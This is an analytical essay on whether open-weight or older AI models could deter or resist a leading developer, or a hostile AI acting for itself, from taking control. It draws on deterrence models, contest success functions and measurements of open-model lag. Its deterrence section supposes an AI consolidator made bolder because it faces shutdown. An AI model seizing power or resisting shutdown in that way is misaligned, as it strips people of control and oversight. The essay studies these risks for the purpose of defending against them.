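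*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) claims that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI brings a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 years, or less than four months at the higher speed, would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was in the past.

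Kokotajlo also explained how one project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than all the others combined. Every project can use whatever anyone has published, plus its own secret discoveries. If the leader makes ten secret discoveries a year and the second-best project makes nine, the leader's advantage grows by one discovery a year. Published work doesn't affect this gap, because both projects can use it. Leaks and spies would reduce the gap, but he didn't expect them to speed up 10 to 100 times along with everything else.

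Kokotajlo's arithmetic supports a six-month threshold less well than he thought. He wrote that a six-month lead would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for six months to be worth 30 years. Kokotajlo later added a note saying that his original argument "made a big mistake". He still believes that gradual progress can lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but he now thinks this is less likely the more widely progress is spread among projects.

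The United States tested its first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Kokotajlo uses this example to show that secrets can last, because the Soviets needed four years even though they had spies in the American project. The example is also evidence against a short threshold, because the United States did not bring the Soviet Union under its control while it had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. For most of that time, the United States had fewer than 100 bombs and only slow bombers to deliver them, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, equipped with older weapons.

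This may be the best historical case that older technology can limit a leader, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. It took years to produce nuclear weapons in large numbers, whereas a company can copy a new AI onto its chips almost immediately. The company would benefit in hacking or research at once, but would still have to wait for robots and weapons. American leaders also had moral and political reasons not to start another war, which a hostile AI might not share. And the Soviet army was already in place, unlike a model that nobody has put to work.

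### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when a temporary lead in AI turns into lasting economic dominance. The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or group of countries, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But the follower also learns from the leader, and the leader gradually runs out of new places to use AI.

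Whether the gaps grow depends on which of these forces is stronger. Call the gap in quality x and the gap in use z, and assume that there is plenty of hardware and that the initial head start is over. In slightly simplified notation, the model is then:

- yearly change in x = a·x + b·z
- yearly change in z = c·x + d·z

If a and d are negative, each gap tends to close on its own. b measures how much wider use improves the AI, and c measures how much better AI widens its use. Both gaps shrink to zero if a + d is negative and a·d is greater than b·c. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so a·d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b·c is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If b and c are both 0.9, b·c is 0.81 and the gaps keep growing, even though the follower is still learning from the leader. If a is positive, better AI directly speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion, and the gaps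 always grow.

A hardware shortage slows the leader at first. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the shortage can eventually protect its lead, because the follower can't afford to keep up.

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The system tended back towards equality in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start had little effect on whether the gap grew but made extreme gaps more common. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year one.

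These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges and aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the parameter a from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so about five in eight runs assumed that better AI speeds up its own improvement. Those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Only about one in twenty of the other runs produced a gap that large. So someone who doubts an intelligence explosion will happen could accept the model and still expect extreme dominance to be rare.

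Even with self-improving AI, the runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to do so. That fits Davidson's view that dominance takes time, at least if it comes through economic growth. But the follower has to act early. Sytsma tested a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich, then does everything it can to restrict the leader's chips, research and investment. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it.

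Sytsma calls the leader's advantage decisive when the gap grows faster than the follower can respond. He accepts that this could change, and he doesn't claim that a much richer leader could force the follower to obey. He also leaves alliances out of his model and assumes that AI does what its owners want.

The follower in this model can improve its own AI and learn from the leader's, so people with only fixed copies would be worse off than the follower. They could still use their old AI more widely. When investment adjusts quickly, income in the model is roughly proportional to the quality of a country's technology multiplied by the total work done by its people and AI, so a country whose technology is half as good can make up for it by getting twice as much work done. That might be possible if the leader is slow to adopt its own AI, but no country could make up for a 100-fold difference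 in quality this way.

### Where the two sides agree

Kokotajlo doesn't conclude from this that people should oppose open models. Buterin wrote that an "open source bad" mentality becomes riskier if his analysis is right, and Kokotajlo agreed. He also shares Buterin's worry about the common assumption that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it has the right goals. He would prefer international regulation of AI development. He expects slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and agrees that this would leave more room to develop and install defences.

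Dickson considers open models both a serious danger and one of the few checks on the power of the leading AI companies. He supports neither a ban nor global surveillance, but he has found no other workable defence against the misuse of open models. He fears that the world may be close to losing them permanently.

Dickson and Kokotajlo still disagree about how much weaker models matter. Dickson thinks a model a year behind the best could cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to have the wrong goals, as long as the most powerful ones have the right goals.

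## Whether an old model must pass a capability threshold

Dickson and Kokotajlo could both be right, because they are thinking of different jobs. A model a year behind may be good enough to help cause a disaster and still be useless against a superintelligence that is trying to outwit it. On the conditional view, an old model's capability therefore has to be judged separately for each job.

### Performance ceilings

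*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. This helps the biggest spenders too, so they can stay ahead while their earlier abilities spread to everyone else.

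Suppose a large company is the first to train a model with some useful ability. A few years later a medium-sized firm can afford to train such a model, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has a much better model. Publishing the weights lets anyone with enough chips use the ability immediately. But a fixed copy gets nothing from the performance effect, so its holder benefits only from cheaper hardware. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, the same budget will run four times as many copies after four years, but none of them will be better at hard problems.

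How much the leader gains from its better model depends on whether the job has a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model adds little. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room for improvement. Ceilings can be practical as well as technical. A voice-controlled device that accepts twenty commands only needs to recognise those twenty, even if a newer model would also understand thousands of rarer words. When leaders approach a ceiling, other developers catch up with them. A fixed copy that has already reached the ceiling continues to match the leader on that job.

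In a zero-sum contest, even a small lead can be very valuable. A slightly faster trading program can take the profit before others reach it, and a lawyer needs a better argument than the other side's, however good both are. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating these contests even if their models are only marginally better.

They also give two reasons why a leader may stay powerful after losing its performance advantage. It may have built its model into products that customers find hard to leave. And it can run far more copies than anyone else, which helps with any job that can be split up.

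### Fixed and moving thresholds

Translation and routine administration have more or less fixed thresholds. If an old model writes acceptable discharge letters for a hospital now, it will write equally acceptable ones in ten years, however good the leader's AI has become. Designing a new vaccine also takes a fixed amount of capability, as long as the virus doesn't change, but that threshold may be too high for today's open-weight models. A model just below a threshold may be almost useless. Language models often improve abruptly at particular tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, although Pilz and colleagues say that most of these jumps look gradual on closer inspection.

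Fixed thresholds can also shift for reasons unrelated to a contest. New drugs are released, parliaments change tax rules, and software companies change their file formats. A leader that controls widely used software could shift a threshold on purpose by changing its formats. But most of these changes are fairly small, and holders can deal with many of them by giving the old model up-to-date documents.

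The capability threshold for an old model rises when someone uses the leader's AI against the old model's user. Pilz and colleagues give a content filter as one example of a practical ceiling. A weak model already catches most harmful phrases, so a better one adds little. That ceiling disappears once the people writing the harmful messages use better AI to get past the filter.

Many jobs combine both kinds of work. A tax office with an old model could keep processing honest returns indefinitely, but it would catch less and less fraud if the fraudsters had the leader's AI. A city might be able to run its water supply with an old model but not protect the pumps from attack. Institutions that want to be independent of a leader therefore need to check that an old model does their daily work well, and also identify which parts of that work someone might want to sabotage and whether they could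 protect those parts without good AI, for example by disconnecting the pumps from the internet.

### The odds for a weaker side

Economists who study wars, lawsuits and lobbying describe the odds with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into chances of winning. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer compares two versions. The older one, from Gordon Tullock, depends on the ratio between the two sides. If the holders of an old model have strength s and the leader has strength l, the holders' chance of winning is

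p = s^m / (s^m + l^m)

The number m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. If the two sides are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning whatever m is. If the holders have one tenth of the leader's strength, their chance is about 9 percent for m = 1, 1 percent for m = 2 and 0.1 percent for m = 3. As m grows, the stronger side's chance approaches 100 percent. The formula can also describe how the two sides divide something. With m = 1, the holders would then get about 9 percent of it rather than a 9 percent chance of getting all of it.

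Applying this formula to AI is only an illustration, because nobody knows what m would be in a contest between an old model and a new one. It would surely differ between, say, hacking and propaganda. Nobody can measure strength in the way the formula requires either, since a model with twice the benchmark score isn't twice as strong. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of such functions even for ordinary conflicts. But the formula does show why people who agree about the size of the gap can disagree about what it means, since they may have different values of m in mind.

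Garfinkel and Skaperdas interpret m as a measure of noise. The more luck matters, the lower m is and the better the weaker side does. They also show how to include a defender's advantage. Suppose this advantage is large enough that the holders would beat an equally strong attacker nine times out of ten. If the holders had only a tenth of the attacker's strength, their chance of winning would be 47 percent for m = 1, 8 percent for m = 2 and 0.9 percent for m = 3. So even a large defender's advantage doesn't help much if the outcome depends mainly on who has the better AI.

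Hirshleifer's alternative formula depends on the difference between the two sides:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − s)))

Here k plays roughly the same role as m. If the leader's strength is 100, the holders' is 10 and k is 0.04, the holders have a 2.7 percent chance. With no strength at all they would still have a 1.8 percent chance, whereas in the ratio version a side that puts in nothing always loses. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio version suits a battle on open ground where both sides know everything and their weapons never fail, and the difference version is better when the losers have places to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired and distracted. Even for an unopposed conqueror, it takes effort to track down everything there is to take. These conditions seem to fit a world with old models on millions of disconnected machines, though a leader with billions of AI workers may not get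 tired.

The choice of formula also matters when everyone's AI improves. If both sides become ten times as strong, the ratio of their strengths stays the same, and so do the odds in Tullock's formula. But the difference grows tenfold, and under the difference formula the weaker side's chance in the example above falls to almost nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference formula for a race between two countries to build superintelligence, though the ratio formula would also have been a reasonable choice. The two give identical results if strength in the difference formula is the logarithm of strength in the ratio formula, so much of the disagreement between them depends on the scale used to measure AI.

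### The paradox of power

Weaker sides sometimes do much better than their resources suggest, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain it with a model in which each side divides its resources between producing things and fighting, and the winner gets everything both have produced. A poorer side gains relatively more by fighting over the richer side's output than by adding a little to the total, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. If one side has 100 units, the other has 50 and m is 1, each puts 37.5 units into fighting and they have equal chances of winning.

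This full equality holds only if the poorer side has more than m/(2 + m) of the richer side's resources, which is a third for m = 1, half for m = 2 and 60 percent for m = 3. With only a tenth, the poorer side would spend everything on fighting and still fall short of equality. But for m = 1 it would still have a 30 percent chance of winning in the model, because the richer side chooses to spend only about 23 of its 100 units on fighting.

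Holders of old models probably could not count on this. The richer side holds back because whatever it spends on fighting reduces what there is to win. A leader that can copy its AI workers cheaply would face less of a trade-off. The holders can put more of their chips and time into resisting, but this won't make their model more capable. This model of conflict also assumes a fight over a single prize, whereas a consolidator wants lasting control. *Fighting Against the Odds* looks at struggles where the winner gets an advantage in all later ones, and finds that this reverses the usual conclusions. Because so much is at stake, the fighting may intensify as the two sides become less equal.

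### How likely failure has to be

The holders don't need a good chance of winning if they can persuade the consolidator not to try. Suppose that success would gain the consolidator G and failure would cost it C, both compared with leaving things as they are. If q is the chance of failure, the attempt is worth (1 − q)G − qC on average. This is negative, and the consolidator is deterred, if

q > G / (G + C)

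If the loss from failure would be twice the gain from success, a chance of failure above one third is enough. With the nine-to-one ratio used earlier, the threshold is 10 percent.

Combining this with the ratio formula gives the strength the holders need. Their chance of winning is the leader's chance of failure, so they deter the leader if s/l is greater than (G/C)^(1/m).

| m | Holders' chance at one tenth of the leader's strength | Strength needed if C is 2 × G | Strength needed if C is 9 × G | C needed to deter at one tenth of the leader's strength |
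| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 50% of the leader's | 11% | 10 × G |
| 2 | 1% | 71% | 33% | 100 × G |
| 3 | 0.1% | 79% | 48% | 1,000 × G |

This kind of deterrence threshold rises as the leader gets stronger. If a leader starts with 120 units of strength and doubles every year while a fixed copy stays at 100, then for m = 2 the copy's chance of winning a contest falls from 41 percent to 15 percent after one year and 1 percent after three. If the leader would lose twice as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, deterrence lasts about three months. If it would lose nine times as much, deterrence lasts about 16 months. A leader that understands this can wait, so in a pure contest a fixed copy mainly delays the leader.

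The result is less bleak if old models also do jobs with fixed thresholds, which don't require beating the leader. Doing those jobs can reduce G, the value of taking control, because power over people is worth more when they depend on one's services. If old copies keep enough hospitals, banks and town halls running to halve the gain from G to G/2, while the loss from failing stays at 2G, the chance of failure needed to deter a consolidator falls from 33 percent to 20 percent.

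A consolidator is harder to deter if it will lose something by not acting, like an AI facing shutdown or a ruler facing prison after the next election. Suppose it gains G if it succeeds, loses C if it fails, and loses L if it does nothing. To deter it, the chance of failure has to exceed (G + L)/(G + C). When C is twice G, this threshold is one third if L is zero and two thirds if L is equal to G. If L is as large as C, no chance of failure is high enough to deter it.

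Whether a consolidator is deterred depends on how likely it thinks failure is, and its estimate may be quite wrong. Roussel and colleagues make a similar point about countries racing to build superintelligence, whose choices depend on how dangerous they think it is. In their model, moderate uncertainty about what it takes to win makes a pause more attractive, since neither country can be confident of victory. Uncertainty about old models might also make a consolidator that isn't overconfident more cautious. Preparations it never hears about can't deter it, so advertising them makes them more of a deterrent, but also easier to attack.

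Deterrence can fail even without any overall plan to take control, if attacking becomes cheap. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a defender who wants to keep a system running and an attacker who wants to break it. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's cost per unit of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender only has to do enough to keep it away. Suppose a hospital values its records system at 100 and pays 1 per unit of effort, a ratio of 0.01. An attacker who would gain 10 and pays 0.5 per unit has a ratio of 0.05 and gives up. If better AI cuts the attacker's cost to 0.05 per unit, its ratio falls to 0.005. The hospital then has to defend itself as hard as it can, and the attacks still continue.

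### Deterrence through the capacity for harm

Old models might also deter a leader because their holders could do damage with them. This argument has some appeal because the ability to cause harm seems to depend on passing a fixed threshold, and a model that is dangerous today doesn't become less capable when the leader gets a better one.

There is a precedent for this in nuclear strategy. Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* describes how Charles de Gaulle planned a French nuclear force that could do so much damage to cities and industry that even a more powerful country would not attack. France only needed to be able to do more damage than an attack on it was worth, which didn't require matching the Soviet Union's weapons. De Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake".

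However, the French government controls its weapons and can decide not to use them. A threat works only if the other side will be spared when it behaves well, and nobody could promise that on behalf of everyone who has downloaded a model. If 10,000 people have a dangerous model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will misuse it that year. That risk is the same whether or not the leader tries to take control, so it gives the leader no reason to hold back. It does give the leader a reason to crack down first on the people who have the model, and much of the public would probably support that.

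The threat would also be hard to believe. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would be against the threatener's interests, or even irrational. Spreading a disease to punish a dictator would kill the dictator's subjects, and perhaps the person who spread it. The people most likely to carry out the threat would be those who don't care about the victims, and nobody should want them to have this power.

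The leader would also not necessarily suffer most from an attack. Pilz and colleagues expect the companies with the best models to be able to protect themselves and others against weaker models in some areas, though perhaps not in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence. If the leader is a company or government that has protected itself, the harm would fall mainly on people without protection. If the leader is an AI acting for itself, a pandemic might not matter to it at all.

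Having several independent decision-makers is sometimes an advantage. During the Cold War, strategists argued for "second centres of decision" because a hostile state might scare off one nuclear-armed ally but not a second (Hoell, 2026). But their argument was about adding one or a few governments, whereas publishing a model's weights gives them to everybody at once. Hoell considers it highly debatable whether even a few more governments could acquire nuclear weapons today without setting off a cascade of other countries doing the same.

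So this is a poor reason to want old models to survive. Vitalik Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" over ones that "hunt down all the wolves". He worries that a powerful AI could take over a global system for hunting down threats and use it to attack. Defences of the first kind, such as clean air and secure software, threaten no one and make a takeover more likely to fail. They also give the leader less of an excuse for a crackdown.

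### Many holders together

Holders who are individually too weak might pass a threshold together, and cooperation matters more when strength is more decisive (a higher m). Suppose ten holders each have a tenth of the leader's strength. If they could combine it perfectly, they would match the leader and have an even chance of winning for any value of m. If each fights separately, the many-sided version of Tullock's formula gives a 50 percent chance that one of them wins for m = 1, 9 percent for m = 2 and 1 percent for m = 3. An even chance would then require 100 such holders for m = 2 and 1,000 for m = 3.

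The strength of old models may well not add up in this way. Varian distinguishes three cases, using the example of a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total effort put into its wall, on the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

Some jobs depend on total effort, such as checking a large amount of software or planning ventilation for thousands of schools. Old models are useful for these jobs because many copies can share the work, but the number of chips may still be a problem. Nearly 1,200 universities with 300 H100s each would have to pool their chips to match the number Meta expected to own by the end of 2024.

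When the outcome depends on the weakest holder, adding holders makes failure more likely. If 100 organisations share a network and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping an intruder out, the chance that all of them succeed is 37 percent. Such an alliance would have to help its worst-defended members first, or keep members' systems separate so that one failure doesn't spread.

When a problem needs only one solution, such as finding a treatment, the outcome depends on the best attempt. If 100 teams each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. But teams that all use the same old model don't have independent chances, because the model tends to fail at the same things wherever it runs. Holders of old models would do better with several different models and human experts who disagree with each other.

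Which case applies to a takeover depends on what the consolidator needs to control. If it needs to control everybody, one country that it can't subdue is enough to stop it. If it needs only one capital city or one army, the strength of the other holders doesn't affect the outcome.

Cooperation also suffers from free riding, because everybody benefits if a takeover fails, including those who did nothing to prevent it. In Varian's simple model of total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. Adding more parties doesn't increase the total effort, even though protecting more people would justify more of it. Real people are more cooperative than this. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, participants free rode least when the smallest contribution decided the result, and most when the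 largest did.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also argue that members of an alliance put less into winning because they expect to quarrel over the spoils afterward. This problem is probably less serious for people resisting a takeover, because one city's independence doesn't reduce another's. But a consolidator could create such a quarrel by offering some members cheap access to its best AI if they stop helping the others.

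An effective alliance would therefore have to prepare extensively. Its members would need to agree on what counts as an attempted takeover, since a careful developer will proceed in steps that each seem too small to fight over. They would need ways to communicate that don't rely on the dominant developer's services, and chips that it can't switch off. They would also need to practise using the old models together. Governments, hospital networks and armies already have some of the necessary organisation, but the millions of people with a model on their laptops mostly don't, and they may not even know who else has one.

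## How far behind open models are and how fast a fixed copy falls back

How long an old model can keep doing a contested job depends on how far behind the leader it starts and how quickly the leader improves. Researchers measure that distance in two ways. The lag is the time since the best closed model first reached the level an open model has now. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two models on the same date.

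Both measures need a common scale, and much of the evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmark results into one score per model. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 benchmarks in the index. The calculation estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10 percent better in any useful sense than GPT-5, which scores 150.

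### Why months don't convert into points

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 in data from Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. OpenAI's best model that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about 6 points more than K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, so the gap in scores grew by more than a quarter while the lag grew by only three days.

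Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. By then K2.6 was almost a year and 22 points behind. The time lag had a little more than doubled since April, and the point gap had almost quadrupled.

For a fixed copy, the lag grows by one day every day. The gap stays the same until a leader releases something better, then jumps. To turn one into the other, you need to know how fast the best models are improving:

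gap ≈ points gained per year × lag in years

That speed varies. The top score rose at about 13 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and then at about 27 points a year from GPT-5.5 Pro to Fable 5.2. A gap of 8 points equals more than seven months of progress at the first speed and less than four at the second. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the scale also shifts a little when Epoch adds new results. OpenAI's o3 had 144 points in Epoch's October 2025 data and 147 in May 2026.

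### What the measurements show

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11 points) from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score so far and measured the lag from the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

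The 5 percent rule favours the open models. If Epoch required an open model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months instead of four. The rule also explains why the two averages seem inconsistent. A gap of 8 points and a lag of four months would imply progress of 24 points a year, far more than the best models were achieving at the time. A lag of six months implies a more plausible 16 points a year.

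*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

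Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can do. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, that length is about 12 hours. The report fits trend lines to METR's data and puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months in this fit, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

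In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models for its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not the best closed model of its time. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

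According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the lag was roughly unchanged in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cybersecurity version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April) and 11 points below the best closed models (171). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in cybersecurity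 at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The longest recent lags are on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't download. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each one and the first open model doing so. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

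| Test | Date | Lag of the best open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI, average since January 2023 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| METR task length, Mozilla's fit | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
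| Cybersecurity version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | November 2026 | 64 days |

### Why the measurements disagree

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. A developer can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public test, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Epoch suspects that open developers do this more than closed ones. But part of the difference between public and private results may come from how people run the private tests. Testers often rent open models from outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of the supposedly private tests.

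An average also hides large differences between skills. Mozilla found Kimi K3 ahead of the closed models at building web pages and almost level with the best of them at working in a command line. In expert office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo rating scale, which by the usual formula means a judge would prefer Fable's work in about 63 percent of comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture from photos.

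The measured lag also depends on the date, because it shrinks when a strong open model comes out and grows until the next one does. Mozilla found an ECI gap of 5 points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch's average of 8 for the first five months of the year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also describes longer cycles, in which a closed developer makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then the others work out how to copy it. It finds that open models took 8.5 months to match the first model that reasoned at length before answering, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first ones that could reliably work as agents. These figures measure how fast a breakthrough spreads, but by the time the open models caught up, the closed developers had released better ones.

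All this makes it hard to say whether open models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a lag of almost 10 months when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, and only 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, however, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. DeepSeek released R1, which had copied the new reasoning method, only 25 days after V3, so open models seem to be catching up if the graph starts with V3 and falling back if it starts with R1.

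Extending such trends is risky. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend in the shrinking lag and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. In figures Raschka published on that day, the best open model was 93 days behind. Extending Mozilla's fit could lead to the same mistake. In that fit, open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months, so open models would overtake closed ones within 11 months if both trends continued.

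I would not read much into the difference between three months and five in any one of these studies.

Most of the evidence fits a lag of roughly half a year. The lag is shorter on public tests and longer on private tests and in cybersecurity.

### How a downloaded copy ages

These lags describe the newest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score, 337, on 1 September. On 3 December, Raschka found it 93 days behind. Its score was still 337, but 29 more days had passed. Fable 5.2, which led the index on 3 December, had 368.

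When Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, it was 71 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. By 3 December 2026 its lag had grown to 934 days, more than two and a half years. On the ECI, it was about 2 points behind the best closed model at release and is now about 46 points behind Fable 5.2.

### If releases stopped

Mozilla's fit makes it possible to estimate how far a copy would fall behind if nobody released another open-weight model. Suppose the copy starts with a lag of L months, and the task length of the best closed model doubles every d months. After t months, the leader can handle tasks longer than the copy's by a factor of

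2^((L + t)/d)

With L = 4.4 and d = 5.5, this factor is 1.7 at release, about 8 after one year and about 160 after three. If the leader starts with 12-hour tasks, after three years it can handle tasks that would take a person about 1,100 hours, while the copy can still handle only tasks of about 7 hours. At full-time hours, 1,100 hours is more than six months of work.

The doubling time is the least certain number here. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate of 7 months and a newer one of about 3.5 months for recent models. The table shows the calculation with both estimates, keeping the lag at 4.4 months.

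| Leader's task length doubles every | At release | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 1.5 times the copy's | 5 times | 17 times | 55 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 36 times | 160 times |
| 3.5 months | 2.4 times | 26 times | 280 times | 3,000 times |

How fast the leader improves matters much more than the exact lag at the start. If open models are 9 months behind, as the private benchmarks suggest, the middle estimate for three years rises from 160 to 290. Changing the doubling time puts it anywhere between 55 and 3,000. So people who disagree about how useful old copies will be in three years should probably focus mainly on how fast the best AI will improve.

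The calculation assumes that the leader progresses at a constant rate and that nobody improves the copy or the software around it. It also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tasks METR has measured. Nobody has tested a model on thousands of different six-month projects, and it isn't clear what completing half of them would mean.

A factor of 160 also doesn't mean that the leader gets 160 times as much done, because people can split a long project into pieces that an old model can handle. But they need to check the pieces. If a project has ten parts and the model gets each right half the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.1 percent. A person who can spot the failures and have the model try again will do much better, but has to understand the whole project.

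### Is the leader speeding up?

AI progress has sped up since 2024 on several measures. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's task lengths began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well several possible curves predict results that weren't used to fit them, and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributes the acceleration to models that reason before they answer.

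A second acceleration would matter more for old copies, because it could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic and concludes that the company has probably already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's graph as showing a rise of 29 points a year, but thinks that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration, would fit nearly as well.

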